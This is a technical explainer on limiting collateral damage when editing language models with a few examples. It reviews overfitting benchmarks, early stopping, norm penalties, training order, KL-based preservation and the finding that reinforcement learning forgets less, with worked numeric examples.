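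The settings are also hard to choose. Doubling $\beta$ from 10 to 20 took focal distillation from its second-best NFR to one worse than no treatment, which the researchers could see because they had 50,000 test images. A developer with 20 spare labelled cases couldn't distinguish an NFR of 2% from one of 7%, since both would most likely produce zero, one or two flips. Interpolation makes different settings easy to try, but it doesn't help the developer tell which is best.

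The reported reductions in NFR are therefore a poor guide to small edits. When Yan and colleagues trained the same network from scratch a second time, focal distillation removed 64% of the flips, but many of those flips came from the new random starting weights, which an edit doesn't have. The most comparable figures come from models that started from the old weights. In those, focal distillation removed 27% of the flips on ImageNet, and interpolation removed half for the voice assistant and somewhat over a third for the news articles. Even those updates used hundreds to hundreds of thousands of new examples and were meant to improve the model in general, not to correct one fault.

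The iNaturalist result is the more worrying precedent for a small preservation set. The network had thousands of correct cases to learn from, but giving their labels extra weight still led it to memorise them and start getting others wrong. A large language model can memorise 20 preservation questions within a few training steps, just as it can memorise the edit examples. A flip penalty on those 20 will then be zero, however many other answers flip from correct to incorrect.

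## How can the model be kept from overfitting the few examples?

A model that fits its edit examples too closely can fail in two ways. It may learn only their wording, and give the new answer to the exact question it trained on but the old answer when the question is reworded. Or it may give the new answer to any question that mentions the subject. Only the second failure is collateral damage, but developers have to address both together, because an edit strong enough to work on reworded questions often changes the answers to other questions too.

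Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, built a benchmark called EVOKE that tests for both. It contains 1,489 edits. For an edit asserting that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, the probes look like this:

| Probe | Example | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Who established Microsoft? | Steve Jobs |
| Same subject | When was Microsoft founded? | Unchanged |
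| Same relation | Who is the founder of Amazon? | Unchanged |
| Edit placed in front | Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | Unchanged |
| Multi-hop | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | The one Jobs attended |

"Steve Jobs" is the *edit target*, the answer the edit trains the model to give. It is wrong on the last four probes, so its probability there should stay near zero. The table gives, in percent, its mean probability after edits to GPT-J and the share of rewordings on which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The last row shows the paper's proposed remedy.

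| Method | Rewordings | Same subject | Same relation | Edit in front | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 15.47 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 4.60 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 45.44 | 0.93 | 1.40 | 7.05 | 3.28 |
| MEND | 54.17 | 12.09 | 13.33 | 36.31 | 3.94 |
| MEMIT | 95.23 | 33.45 | 0.95 | 18.30 | 25.80 |
| ROME | 99.27 | 54.15 | 2.51 | 26.13 | 41.03 |
| ROME with the remedy | 96.27 | 10.18 | 0.73 | 8.93 | 11.12 |

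After ROME edits, the mean probability of the edit's new answer on multi-hop questions rose from 0.27% to 41.03%. For example, a model edited to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes has the opposite problem, because the edit often doesn't carry over to rewordings. It made the new answer more probable than the old one on 99.81% of the original prompts but on fewer than half of the rewordings.

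The same-subject questions are the clearest evidence of collateral damage, because the edit shouldn't affect them. Before the edit, the correct answer was more probable than the edit target on 80% of them. After a ROME edit, this was true of only 7%, so the edited model could rank the correct answer first on at most 7% of them. The drop isn't a count of negative flips, because the original model may have already got some of these questions wrong by giving a third answer.

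ROME and MEMIT did little harm to answers about other companies. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, found the same pattern with MEMIT in newer Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The edit target outranked the correct answer on 70% to 75% of questions about the same subject, but on only 18% to 21% when the same question was asked about another subject. They explain that MEMIT learns a new internal vector for the subject, which fits the rule "say Steve Jobs whenever Microsoft appears" as well as it fits "Steve Jobs founded Microsoft".

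Editing also tends to leave the old answer in the model. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that the old answer stayed among the ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases after ROME edits, and suggests that the edit adds a stronger competing signal instead of erasing the old one. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) links that signal to "overattention", in which the edited model attends too heavily to the subject. If this link is right, it would help explain why the signal also interferes with other questions about the subject.

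Multi-hop results depend partly on how people use the model. When Ye and colleagues edited recent chat models and questioned them in ordinary conversation, even older editing methods answered many complex questions well. A chat model can recall the new fact first and then reason from it, whereas most benchmarks make the model complete a sentence directly. But reasoning is less likely to help with questions like "When was Microsoft founded?", where the model only has to recall a fact it already had.

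### Training the model to use the fact, not repeat it

The remedy in the last row of the table is called Learn the Inference (LTI). It starts from the observation that an unedited model often uses a new fact sensibly when the fact appears in its prompt. The method runs in three steps:

1. Give the original model the prompt "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs", followed by the edit question. Record its internal vector for "Microsoft" at a middle layer and its output probabilities.
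2. Give the model being edited the question alone. Penalise the KL divergence of its vector and its output probabilities from the recorded ones.
3. Add the usual loss on the new answer, and minimise the weighted sum.

The original model's output probabilities are a softer target than the bare answer "Steve Jobs", so training pushes the probability of that answer less strongly towards 100%. They seem to account for most of the method's improvement over plain ROME. When Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty on output probabilities, the method performed about as badly as plain ROME.

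LTI cut the target's mean probability on multi-hop questions from 41.03% to 11.12%, while the score on rewordings fell only from 99.27% to 96.27%. The remaining damage is larger than these averages show, because on same-subject questions the edit target still outranked the correct answer 72% of the time. LTI also works only if the original model accepts the new fact when prompted with it, and it works best for facts that fit a subject-relation-object pattern, which many behavioural corrections don't. Ye and colleagues, three of whom also worked on LTI, later beat its MEMIT version with a baseline that changed only a few settings, so LTI's added complexity may be unnecessary.

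### Stopping before the model is certain

The usual loss, $-\log p$, never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps raising the new answer's probability after it has become the model's top choice. If only two answers are plausible, a probability of $p$ means the new answer's logit is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ higher than the other's. Going from 90% to 99% raises this gap from 2.2 to 4.6, which doesn't change the model's answer to the edit question but may change its answers to other questions.

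Suppose that the old answer to the edit question leads by 3 before the edit. A rewording moves half as far as the edit question, and its old answer also leads by 3. Another question about the same subject moves 0.3 times as far, and its correct answer leads the edit target by 2. (These numbers are invented, and the fixed ratios hold only approximately in a real network.)

| Probability at which training stops | Shift on the edit question | Shift on the rewording (needs more than 3) | Shift on the other question (must stay below 2) |
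|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.2 | 2.6, old answer remains | 1.6, still correct |
| 96% | 6.2 | 3.1, new answer | 1.9, still correct |
| 99% | 7.6 | 3.8, new answer | 2.3, now wrong |

The model answers the edited question, its rewording and the other question correctly only if training stops when the probability of the new answer is between about 95% and 97.5%. Stopping earlier leaves the edit too weak to change the answer to the rewording, and stopping later makes the model get the other question wrong.

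Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, measured how far past the threshold real edits go. They studied ROME-style methods, which work in two stages. Gradient descent first finds an internal vector that makes the model produce the new answer, and a formula then changes one or more weight matrices so that they output this vector. They compared the probability of edited facts with that of facts the model already knew:

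| Model and method | Known facts | Edited facts, usual stopping | Edited facts, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, EMMET | 49% | 99% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 49% | 77% | 41% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 39% | 98% | 39% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 39% | 65% | 14% |

EMMET is a version of ROME that can make many edits at once, and AlphaEdit is a variant of MEMIT that restricts the direction of each weight change. Across three models, confidence in the edited facts ranged from 65% to 99%. In the most extreme cases it was 98% to 99%, about twice the model's confidence in facts it had learnt in training.

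The early-stopping rule applies to the gradient-descent stage. It uses several versions of the edit prompt, each with a different random prefix, and stops training after the first step at which the new answer is the most likely next token in every version. Ordinary early stopping waits until the loss stops improving on held-out examples, which a developer may not have. This rule needs only the edit prompt and some random text, and it also cut the time per edit by 39% to 76%.

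The rule can stop too soon, because the weight change in the next stage may not reproduce the vector exactly. With MEMIT on GPT2-XL, the edited facts ended up with a mean probability of only 14%. After 10,000 edits, early stopping lowered the score on rewordings from 79.9% to 73.7% for the same model and method. A developer can guard against this by checking the rule again after changing the weights, and continuing if the new answer is no longer the most likely one.

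#### A target below certainty

A developer can train towards a probability below 1 instead of stopping early. *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this separately for each token. After "Donald" in an answer about the US president, a model needs hardly any training to predict "Trump". Ordinary training still pushes up the probability of "Trump" at every step, so the model overfits that token while it is still learning to predict "Donald".

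Their method, OVERTONE, gives each token a target that mixes the correct answer with the model's own current predictions, after removing unlikely tokens:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}=\lambda\,\delta_{\text{correct}}+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{model}}$$

Here $\delta_{\text{correct}}$ puts all the probability on the correct token, and $\lambda$ is its weight in the mixture. If the model gives "Trump" 80% and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the target is 90%. When a wrong token would still be the most likely in the mixture, as often happens in the first few steps, the method uses $\delta_{\text{correct}}$ alone as the target. It stops training on a token once the model's prediction is close enough to the target.

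A model can overfit in this way even when its training loss is low. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on single facts with LoRA, the loss on rewordings fell throughout training. The loss on questions that required reasoning from the new fact fell at first, then rose well above its level before the edit, so monitoring only the rewordings would not have shown a developer when to stop training.

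#### Small learning rates

A small learning rate makes any stopping rule more precise. If each step adds 0.5 to the new answer's lead, a rule that checks after every step overshoots by at most 0.5, whereas a step of 4 can take the new answer from slightly behind to nearly certain. But a small learning rate doesn't prevent overfitting, because enough small steps can reach the same confidence. With a fixed number of steps, it may also leave the old answer in place. It is therefore safer to choose a small rate and let the stopping rule determine the number of steps.

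### Limiting the size of the change

Gupta and colleagues also found that every edit increased the norm (overall size) of the edited weight matrices. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, it had grown more than tenfold. The edited layers then contributed about 85% of the total size of the vectors that the model's components add together, outweighing the rest of the network.

To prevent this, they added a penalty to the formula that computes the weight change. The new matrix $\hat W$ now has to keep the sum of three quantities low:

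1. the change in its outputs for existing knowledge,
2. the error in its output for the new fact,
3. $\lambda_n\|\hat W-W_0\|_F^2$, which is the sum of the squared changes to all its entries, multiplied by a strength $\lambda_n$.

The cost of the penalty is easiest to see for a single edit without the first quantity. Let $k$ be the layer's input for the edited fact and $r$ the wanted change in its output. The best weight change is then

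$$\Delta=\frac{r\,k^\top}{\|k\|^2+\lambda_n}$$

Without the penalty, the output for $k$ changes by exactly $r$. Setting $\lambda_n=\|k\|^2$ halves this change, but it also halves the change for every other input, so in this simple case the penalty makes the edit weaker without making it more selective. It does protect answers whose margins are wide enough to withstand the halved change but not the full one.

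These are the CounterFact scores after 10,000 edits with MEMIT, made in batches of 100.

| Model and safeguard | Edit success | Rewordings | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, norm penalty | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, both | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% |
| GPT2-XL, none | 94.0% | 79.9% | 57.9% |
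| GPT2-XL, early stopping | 91.4% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT2-XL, norm penalty | 93.9% | 80.9% | 58.0% |
| GPT2-XL, both | 93.2% | 78.0% | 60.0% |

On Llama-3-8B the norm penalty improved everything, largely because later edits no longer destroyed earlier ones. On GPT2-XL, where MEMIT had not collapsed, the penalty made little difference. A developer with five edits is probably closer to the GPT2-XL case, since the norm growth that the penalty prevents builds up over thousands of edits. The high confidence in edited facts matters more for small edits, because it appeared even when each update contained a single fact.

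Other methods limit the size of the edit in different ways. *SUIT* (2025) penalises the size of the vector found in the gradient-descent stage, alongside a KL penalty. The limited fine-tuning in the EVOKE table sets a maximum distance that any one weight may move. When Zhang and colleagues raised that maximum, the edits worked better on rewordings but also overfitted more, and overfitting was already severe by the time the edits handled rewordings well. The tight limit may not be the only cause of weak edits, though. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method trains only on the last token of the answer, which severely reduces its success.

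### Varying the examples

A developer can often make more training text from the same few examples. The easiest way is to put unrelated text in front of the edit prompt, so that the model doesn't learn to give the new answer only at the start of a passage. When Yang and colleagues added five such prefixes to each of 3,000 CounterFact edits, success on reworded prompts rose from 33% to 51% for Llama-3-8B and from 12% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, while general benchmark scores hardly changed. But most of the reworded prompts in that test are the original prompt with irrelevant text in front, so they closely match the training text. Adding prefixes doesn't teach the model synonyms, such as "established" for "founded".

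Prefixes also do not stop the new answer from spreading. ROME uses them, yet its edit target had a mean probability of 54% on other questions about the same subject.

Training on real paraphrases helps the model handle rewordings but can make the edit spread further to prompts it shouldn't affect. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write paraphrases of each fact and trained MEMIT on five of them. The edited model did better on rewordings but worse on every other EVOKE probe. They suggest it learnt to give the new answer however a sentence about the subject was phrased.

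Adding five other facts about the same subject, such as where Microsoft has its headquarters, improved the results on all the overfitting probes. These hard negatives directly rule out the shortcut of saying "Steve Jobs" whenever Microsoft appears. The gain on same-subject questions may not extend to very different ones, because the researchers built the extra facts to resemble the test prompts. LTI still did better without any extra facts. For a developer who can't use LTI, a mixture of paraphrases and same-subject facts is a reasonable choice, provided someone checks the facts first, since a wrong one could teach the model a new mistake.

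### Training on all the examples together

Editing studies often fine-tune on one example until the model has memorised it, then move to the next and never return. Yang and colleagues call this *depth-first* training. Standard fine-tuning is *breadth-first*, which means it goes through the whole set repeatedly, taking only a small step on each example or group of examples.

A linear model shows why the order matters. Suppose its two weights start at zero, the input $(1,0)$ should score 1, and the input $(0.6,0.8)$ should score −1. Fitting the first input exactly gives weights of $(1,0)$. Fitting the second exactly then moves them to $(0.04,-1.28)$, and the score for the first input falls from 1 to 0.04. If training repeats these two steps, that score is 0.65 after the second pass and 0.88 after the third. Both scores approach their targets because training keeps returning to each input.

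Yang and colleagues compared the two orders on 1,000 question-answer edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using one example per step for both. They had the model generate its answers freely, which avoids the inflated scores that teacher forcing produces. They measured general capability as the average score on five benchmarks, which was 57.3% for the unedited model.

| Method and order | Reliability | Generality | General capability |
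|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer fine-tuning, depth-first | 75.3% | 67.2% | 28.3% |
| One-layer fine-tuning, breadth-first | 99.7% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| AdaLoRA (a variant of LoRA), depth-first | 3.8% | 3.3% | 44.8% |
| AdaLoRA, breadth-first | 90.5% | 69.7% | 49.9% |

With depth-first training, later edits overwrote earlier ones. By the end, one-layer fine-tuning gave the right answer for 96% of the last 200 edits but only 51% of the first 200. Breadth-first training reached 97% to 99% on every group.

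The order alone didn't preserve the model's general abilities. Mini-batches, which average the gradients of several examples before each step, recovered much of the remaining loss for one-layer fine-tuning. Averaging cancels some of the weight changes that suit one example but not the others. But larger batches made the edits generalise somewhat less well, especially with AdaLoRA.

Combining breadth-first order, mini-batches and a better choice of layer gave 99.0% reliability, 75.8% generality and 57.0% general capability after 3,000 edits to the same model. That is a strong result for large sets of edits, but the study used general benchmarks instead of a locality test, and these easily miss a few broken answers about each edited subject.

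With a single edit example, the two orders are identical, and the only protection is to stop training early. With five examples, the developer can put all of them in every batch. If a sixth fault turns up later, the same study suggests adding an edit for it to the other five and training on the whole set again, rather than on the new edit alone.

### Changing the model's internal state instead

*REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and changes the vectors that pass between layers. Suppose the edit is meant to make the model say that Google, not Apple, created the A5 chip. A language model writes pairs of sentences that are identical except that one names Apple and the other Google. REACT runs 512 pairs through the model being edited, summarises how the internal vectors differ, and uses a small trained component to turn that summary into a direction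 for the edit. It adds a multiple of this direction at each layer, but only when a separate classifier labels the input as concerning the edited fact.

Using many sentences should separate the change of fact from the wording of any one example. On CounterFact with Llama-3.1-8B, REACT scored 95.6% for reliability, 82.2% for generality and 100% for locality, while MEMIT scored 99.8%, 52.3% and 94.7%. On EVOKE's same-subject questions, the mean probability of the edit target was 0% with REACT and 60.3% with MEMIT.

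However, the correct answers to those same-subject questions had a mean probability of only 30.0% with REACT, compared with 56.1% with GRACE. GRACE changes almost nothing beyond the exact edit prompt, so its figure is probably close to the original model's. Zhong and colleagues present REACT's moderate figures as deliberate caution, but an edit shouldn't lower confidence in correct answers outside its scope, even if it also suppresses one particular wrong answer.

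REACT also needs extensive training before it can work from a few examples. A new edit may need just one fact, but Zhong and colleagues first trained the system on 10,000 CounterFact edits, which took 40 hours on a GPU, plus another 12 for the classifier. They say that getting the best results on a different kind of data usually requires further training on that data. A developer correcting an overcautious refusal would need to train REACT on many similar corrections before it could work from three examples.

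### Choosing the settings without spare examples

*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) found that the best fixed strength of regularisation varied greatly with the editing method, model and dataset, so the best setting for one setup can't simply be copied to another. The paper proposes adjusting the strength for each edit, allowing larger changes where the model's existing knowledge is weak.

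Five examples give a developer little evidence that an edit generalises. The original model's average confidence in facts it already knows can still serve as a rough guide to how confident the edited model should be in a new fact. The developer can also measure damage without edit examples, by comparing the original and edited models on a validation set of other questions.

The developer can write ten rewordings of each example, train on five and test on the other five. This checks only whether the correction carries over to new wording. To check whether it carries over to new cases, they can train on four of the five examples and test on the fifth, repeating this with each example held out in turn. Five results are too few to tell similar settings apart, but they would expose an edit that fails on every held-out case.

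The developer can get more evidence from practice edits on similar faults for which they have plenty of labelled cases. They hide all but five cases of each fault, try several settings with the same model and method, and use the hidden cases to check which settings generalise and which do damage. This relies on the practice faults resembling the real one, so settings chosen on facts about companies are a poor guide to correcting refusals.

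It makes sense to start with a weak setting and strengthen it only until the held-out rewordings succeed. If other answers break before that point, no setting of that kind will work. In the earlier example, the rewording needed a shift of more than 6 on the edit question. If the other question had moved 0.4 times as far as the edit question, instead of 0.3, its answer would have broken at a shift of 5. The developer would then have to change how the edit spreads, for instance by adding the other question to the training data with its correct answer.

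## How well does staying close to the original outputs protect behaviour nobody labelled?

Flip penalties need labelled answers, but a KL penalty can use any text. With edit examples $E$ and unlabelled preservation text $R$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}-\log p_\theta(y|x)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)$$

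Here $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalises drift from the original model $p_{\theta_0}$. For a language model, the second sum usually runs over every position in the text and compares the two models' next-token predictions.

When training starts, the edited model is identical to the original, so the divergence between their outputs and its slope are both zero. The penalty therefore has no effect on the first step and begins to pull outputs back only once they have moved. An edit that takes one or two large steps gets little protection from the penalty.

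KL divergence also depends on which model comes first. Suppose the original model gives the right answer 90% and a wrong one 10%, and the edit makes them equally likely:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{edited})=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.37$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{edited}\,\|\,\text{original})=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx0.51$$

With the original model first, each answer counts in proportion to the probability the original gave it, so the penalty is large when the edit suppresses an answer that used to be common. With the edited model first, the penalty is large when the edit promotes an answer that used to be rare, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. More extreme probabilities make the difference clearer:

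| Original model | Edited model | Original first | Edited first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 50% and 50% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99.9% and 0.1% | 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 50% and 50% | 99.9% and 0.1% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

The second row shows "Opel" spreading to a question about Ford, and the penalty for this is about four times as large when the edited model comes first. The third row could be an edit that makes the model use only one of two equally good phrasings. Its answers are still just as correct, but putting the original model first gives this change a large penalty.

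In either direction, the penalty also protects the original model's mistakes. Correcting a wrong answer that the model held with 90% confidence is penalised as much as breaking a right answer held with the same confidence. Weighting the penalty by correctness, as focal distillation does, would reduce this problem but needs labels.

### What an average divergence can hide

A small average divergence from the original model can hide a large change on one prompt. An average of 0.001 over 1,000 prompts could mean that the outputs changed slightly on every prompt, so that answers the original model gave 90% probability now get about 88.6%. It could also mean that the outputs didn't change on 999 prompts and the last has a divergence of 1, which is enough to lower an answer's probability from 90% to about 24%. In that case, the model has lost an answer.

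A low average divergence limits how many confident answers can flip. When the divergence is computed with the original model first, bringing a 90% answer down to a tie adds at least 0.37 to the total. An average of 0.001 over 1,000 prompts is a total of 1, which allows at most two such losses. The average doesn't protect answers that the model only narrowly preferred. If an edit made the 51–49 swap from the earlier Ford and Opel example on every prompt, all 1,000 answers would flip and the average would still be below 0.001. A developer who reports an average should therefore also report the largest divergences and the number of flipped answers.

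### One example per behaviour, with a cap on damage

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes this kind of preservation a requirement for every edit. The edited model must predict ordinary text almost as well as the original. It learns each behaviour from one *canonical example*, a simple statement of a behaviour to encourage or avoid, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", and is tested only on more complex text.

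They built or adapted six datasets. Five of them work like this:

| Behaviour | Canonical example | Test | Counts as success | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | "The capital of Romania is" the right city | A descriptive paragraph that leads up to the capital | At least 20% probability on the capital | A paragraph that leads up to another city in the country |
| Company heads | "The CEO of Renault is Luca de Meo" | A paragraph about the company | At least 5% on the name | The head of a company not in the training set |
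| Stereotypes | A group with an attribute to avoid | A natural sentence expressing the stereotype | Less than 0.1% on the attribute | A definition of the group |
| Pronouns | "The nurse said", with "she" and "he" to be balanced | Longer sentences about the same job | Neither pronoun more than 1.5 times as likely as the other | A sentence that has already given the person's pronoun |
| Verb forms | "The pilots screen", not "screens" | Sentences with more complex grammar | The right form at least 16 times as likely | General sentences with the same subjects and verbs |

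The sixth teaches facts about newly prominent people and things from a single paragraph. Success is judged against a threshold because natural text rarely has only one good continuation. For example, after a paragraph about Mauritius, "the" may be as reasonable a next word as "Port".

The limit on damage compares the average loss on a general collection of text, $G$, before and after the edit:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_G[-\log p_\theta(x)]}{\mathbb{E}_G[-\log p_{\theta_0}(x)]}\le1+\epsilon$$

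Hewitt and colleagues used three values of $\epsilon$, which allow the loss to rise by 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. Like perplexity, the loss is an average, so even the strictest cap would let an edit divide the probability of one token in 100,000 by 20 if the model's loss was 3. Better predictions elsewhere can also offset worse ones, because the loss measures how well a model predicts the text rather than how closely it follows the original model. The hard negatives are meant to detect damage that the cap misses, but the setting doesn't limit that damage.

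All the fine-tuning methods in the study added a penalty to the loss based on the KL divergence between the edited and original models' outputs, with the edited model as the first argument. In early trials, this worked better than a penalty on changes to important weights. The KL penalty and the cap used separate portions of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

#### Which method did best depended on the model

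The first experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and allowed the loss to rise by 0.01%. LoRA generally did best, but balancing pronouns with it made the model considerably worse on the hard negatives, where the right pronoun was already known. Training all the weights did worst on average, and the paper suggests that it can't keep its changes local. No method made a meaningful difference to stereotypes or to the newly prominent subjects.

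MEMIT did the least harm to hard negatives, mainly because its edits barely spread to the test paragraphs. It normally receives the subject of each fact separately, but here it did not. When Hewitt and colleagues marked the subject in each example, MEMIT's gain on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia rose from 2.7 to 21.0 percentage points for capitals, from 1.7 to 21.8 for company heads and from 7.3 to 32.2 for pronouns. It still gained almost nothing on stereotypes or verb forms. So for a factual edit, marking the subject can matter more than the choice of method.

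The other main experiment used a Backpack, a language model designed to be easier to change. It stores several *sense vectors* for each token in its vocabulary, about 800,000 in all. To predict the next token, it adds up the sense vectors of the tokens so far, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the context. *Sense fine-tuning* scores each sense vector by how much weight it gets in the canonical example, minus a multiple of the weight it gets in ordinary text. It then trains the ten or so highest-scoring vectors for each example and freezes nearly everything else.

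For a fact about Nauru, one of the chosen vectors belongs to "aur", a fragment of the country's name. Training moves that vector towards the name of the capital, which raises the capital's score wherever the model gives the vector weight. The model never uses the vector on text without that fragment, so its predictions there stay the same.

The table shows the average gain in success rate across the six datasets, in percentage points. The starting averages were 29.6% for the 170-million-parameter Backpack and 40.2% for GPT-J.

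| Model and permitted rise in loss | All weights trained | LoRA | Sense fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, 0.1% | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Backpack, 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Backpack, 0.001% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-J, 0.1% | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-J, 0.01% | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-J, 0.001% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

On the Backpack, LoRA came last at every cap, the reverse of its result on Pythia. Under the strictest cap, sense fine-tuning kept more than half its gain, while the other two methods lost nearly all of theirs. The gain it kept averaged 4.8 points, but most of that came from pronouns (12.0) and verb forms (10.6). For capitals it gained 2.6 points, not far above the 2.0 from training all the weights. Sense fine-tuning also damaged the hard negatives more than the other methods did at the looser caps, though this damage was close to zero at the strictest cap.

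GPT-J has no sense vectors, so Hewitt and colleagues edited the small Backpack and added the resulting change in its log-probabilities to those of GPT-J:

$$\log p_{\text{GPT-J, new}}=\log p_{\text{GPT-J}}+\beta\big(\log p_{\text{Backpack, edited}}-\log p_{\text{Backpack}}\big)+\text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. This method does not alter GPT-J's weights, and $\beta$ scales the change to keep the combined model within the cap. The method did best only at the strictest cap. Editing GPT-J directly does better when the developer can accept a little more damage.

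These experiments train the model on between 20 and 1,000 behaviours at once, depending on the dataset, with one example of each. Hewitt and colleagues chose the learning rate, the KL weight and other settings using separate examples and tests of similar behaviours, then applied those settings to the examples used for the final results. They found this search crucial because all the methods were very sensitive to the settings when they had to stay within a cap. A developer with a single odd fault and no similar cases to tune on would have to guess the settings.

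### Measuring drift on the new task

Both the KL penalty and the cap on loss need a sample of the behaviour to preserve. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that a developer can predict the damage without such a sample. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on inputs from the new task, predicted how much performance the model lost on old tasks.

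They first compared two kinds of training. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model on answers supplied from outside. In *online reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely. The reward depended only on whether the answer succeeded, and the researchers added no KL penalty.

They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and they trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. They measured forgetting in the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old performance as they improved. Models trained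 by supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost much more of their old performance, especially when they learned mathematics.

To find out what predicted the losses, they moved to a small image classifier that they could train many times. It first learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. The new task used only digits and counted an answer as right if it had the correct parity, so for a picture of a 4, any even digit would do. Forgetting was the drop in accuracy on clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic curve could explain from each measurement:

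| Measurement | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, original first | 96% |
| KL divergence on the new task, edited first | 93% |
| Total variation (another distance between output distributions) | 80% |
| Changes in weights, by three measures | 34% to 58% |
| Changes in internal activations, by two measures | 52% to 55% |

For the language models, KL explained 71%, a weaker but still strong relation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates.

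#### Why reinforcement learning moves the model less

Suppose the original classifier, given a picture of a 4, assigns 60% probability to "4", 10% to "2" and 30% to odd digits. If any even digit counts as correct, the model has to eliminate the 30% on odd digits to be right every time. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and rewards both even digits, which in the simplest case scales them up in proportion, to 86% and 14%. The KL divergence from the original, with the edited model as the first argument, is then $\ln(1/0.7)\approx0.36$. If the supervised labels are always "2" instead, the model becomes equally accurate, but the divergence is $\ln(1/0.1)\approx2.3$.

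Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all distributions that are always right, the one made by scaling up the original model's rewarded answers diverges least from the original. They also prove that, under further conditions, repeated reinforcement learning ends at the closest solution the model can represent. Both proofs use the divergence computed with the edited model first, but forgetting followed the divergence with the original model first slightly more closely, so the theory doesn't fully explain the measurements. They also say that nobody yet knows how a larger divergence on a new task disrupts old ones.

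Supervised fine-tuning can limit forgetting as well as reinforcement learning does, depending on the answers it trains on. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated which correct labels would change the model least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers written by a reinforcement-trained model also matched that model's trade-off. In a separate comparison on the chemistry questions, it mattered whether the model trained on its own current answers, but learning from wrong answers as well as right ones made little difference.

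When a fault has many acceptable corrections, a developer can train on ones that the original model was already fairly likely to produce. For an unnecessary refusal, they could sample several replies from the model, keep the good ones and train on those instead of on replies written by a person. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on whole tasks, so it is an inference that this would protect other behaviour after an edit with three or five examples.

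Factual edits leave much less choice. If "Opel" is the only right answer and the original model gives it a probability of 1%, any model that always answers "Opel" has a divergence of at least $\ln(1/0.01)\approx4.6$ on that question. Eight samples from the original model would also have only about an 8% chance of including the answer. Divergence on the edit question is therefore little help in choosing between methods, because it will be large after any successful edit, whether or not the model now attributes the F-150 to Opel.

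### Replications and exceptions

Other studies support the finding that reinforcement learning forgets less, but they find a weaker link to KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning produced smaller divergences and less forgetting on other tasks than supervised fine-tuning. But across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which means divergence explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting in a straight-line fit. The paper estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so noise may partly explain the weak correlation.

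*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relation while teaching new knowledge to two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. On the KUP dataset, more divergence went with more forgetting in both models. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, divergence often correlated negatively with losses in instruction-following, so models that had moved further sometimes forgot less. Each correlation rests on six points, which are too few to overturn the original result but enough to show that the relation does not hold for every kind of update.

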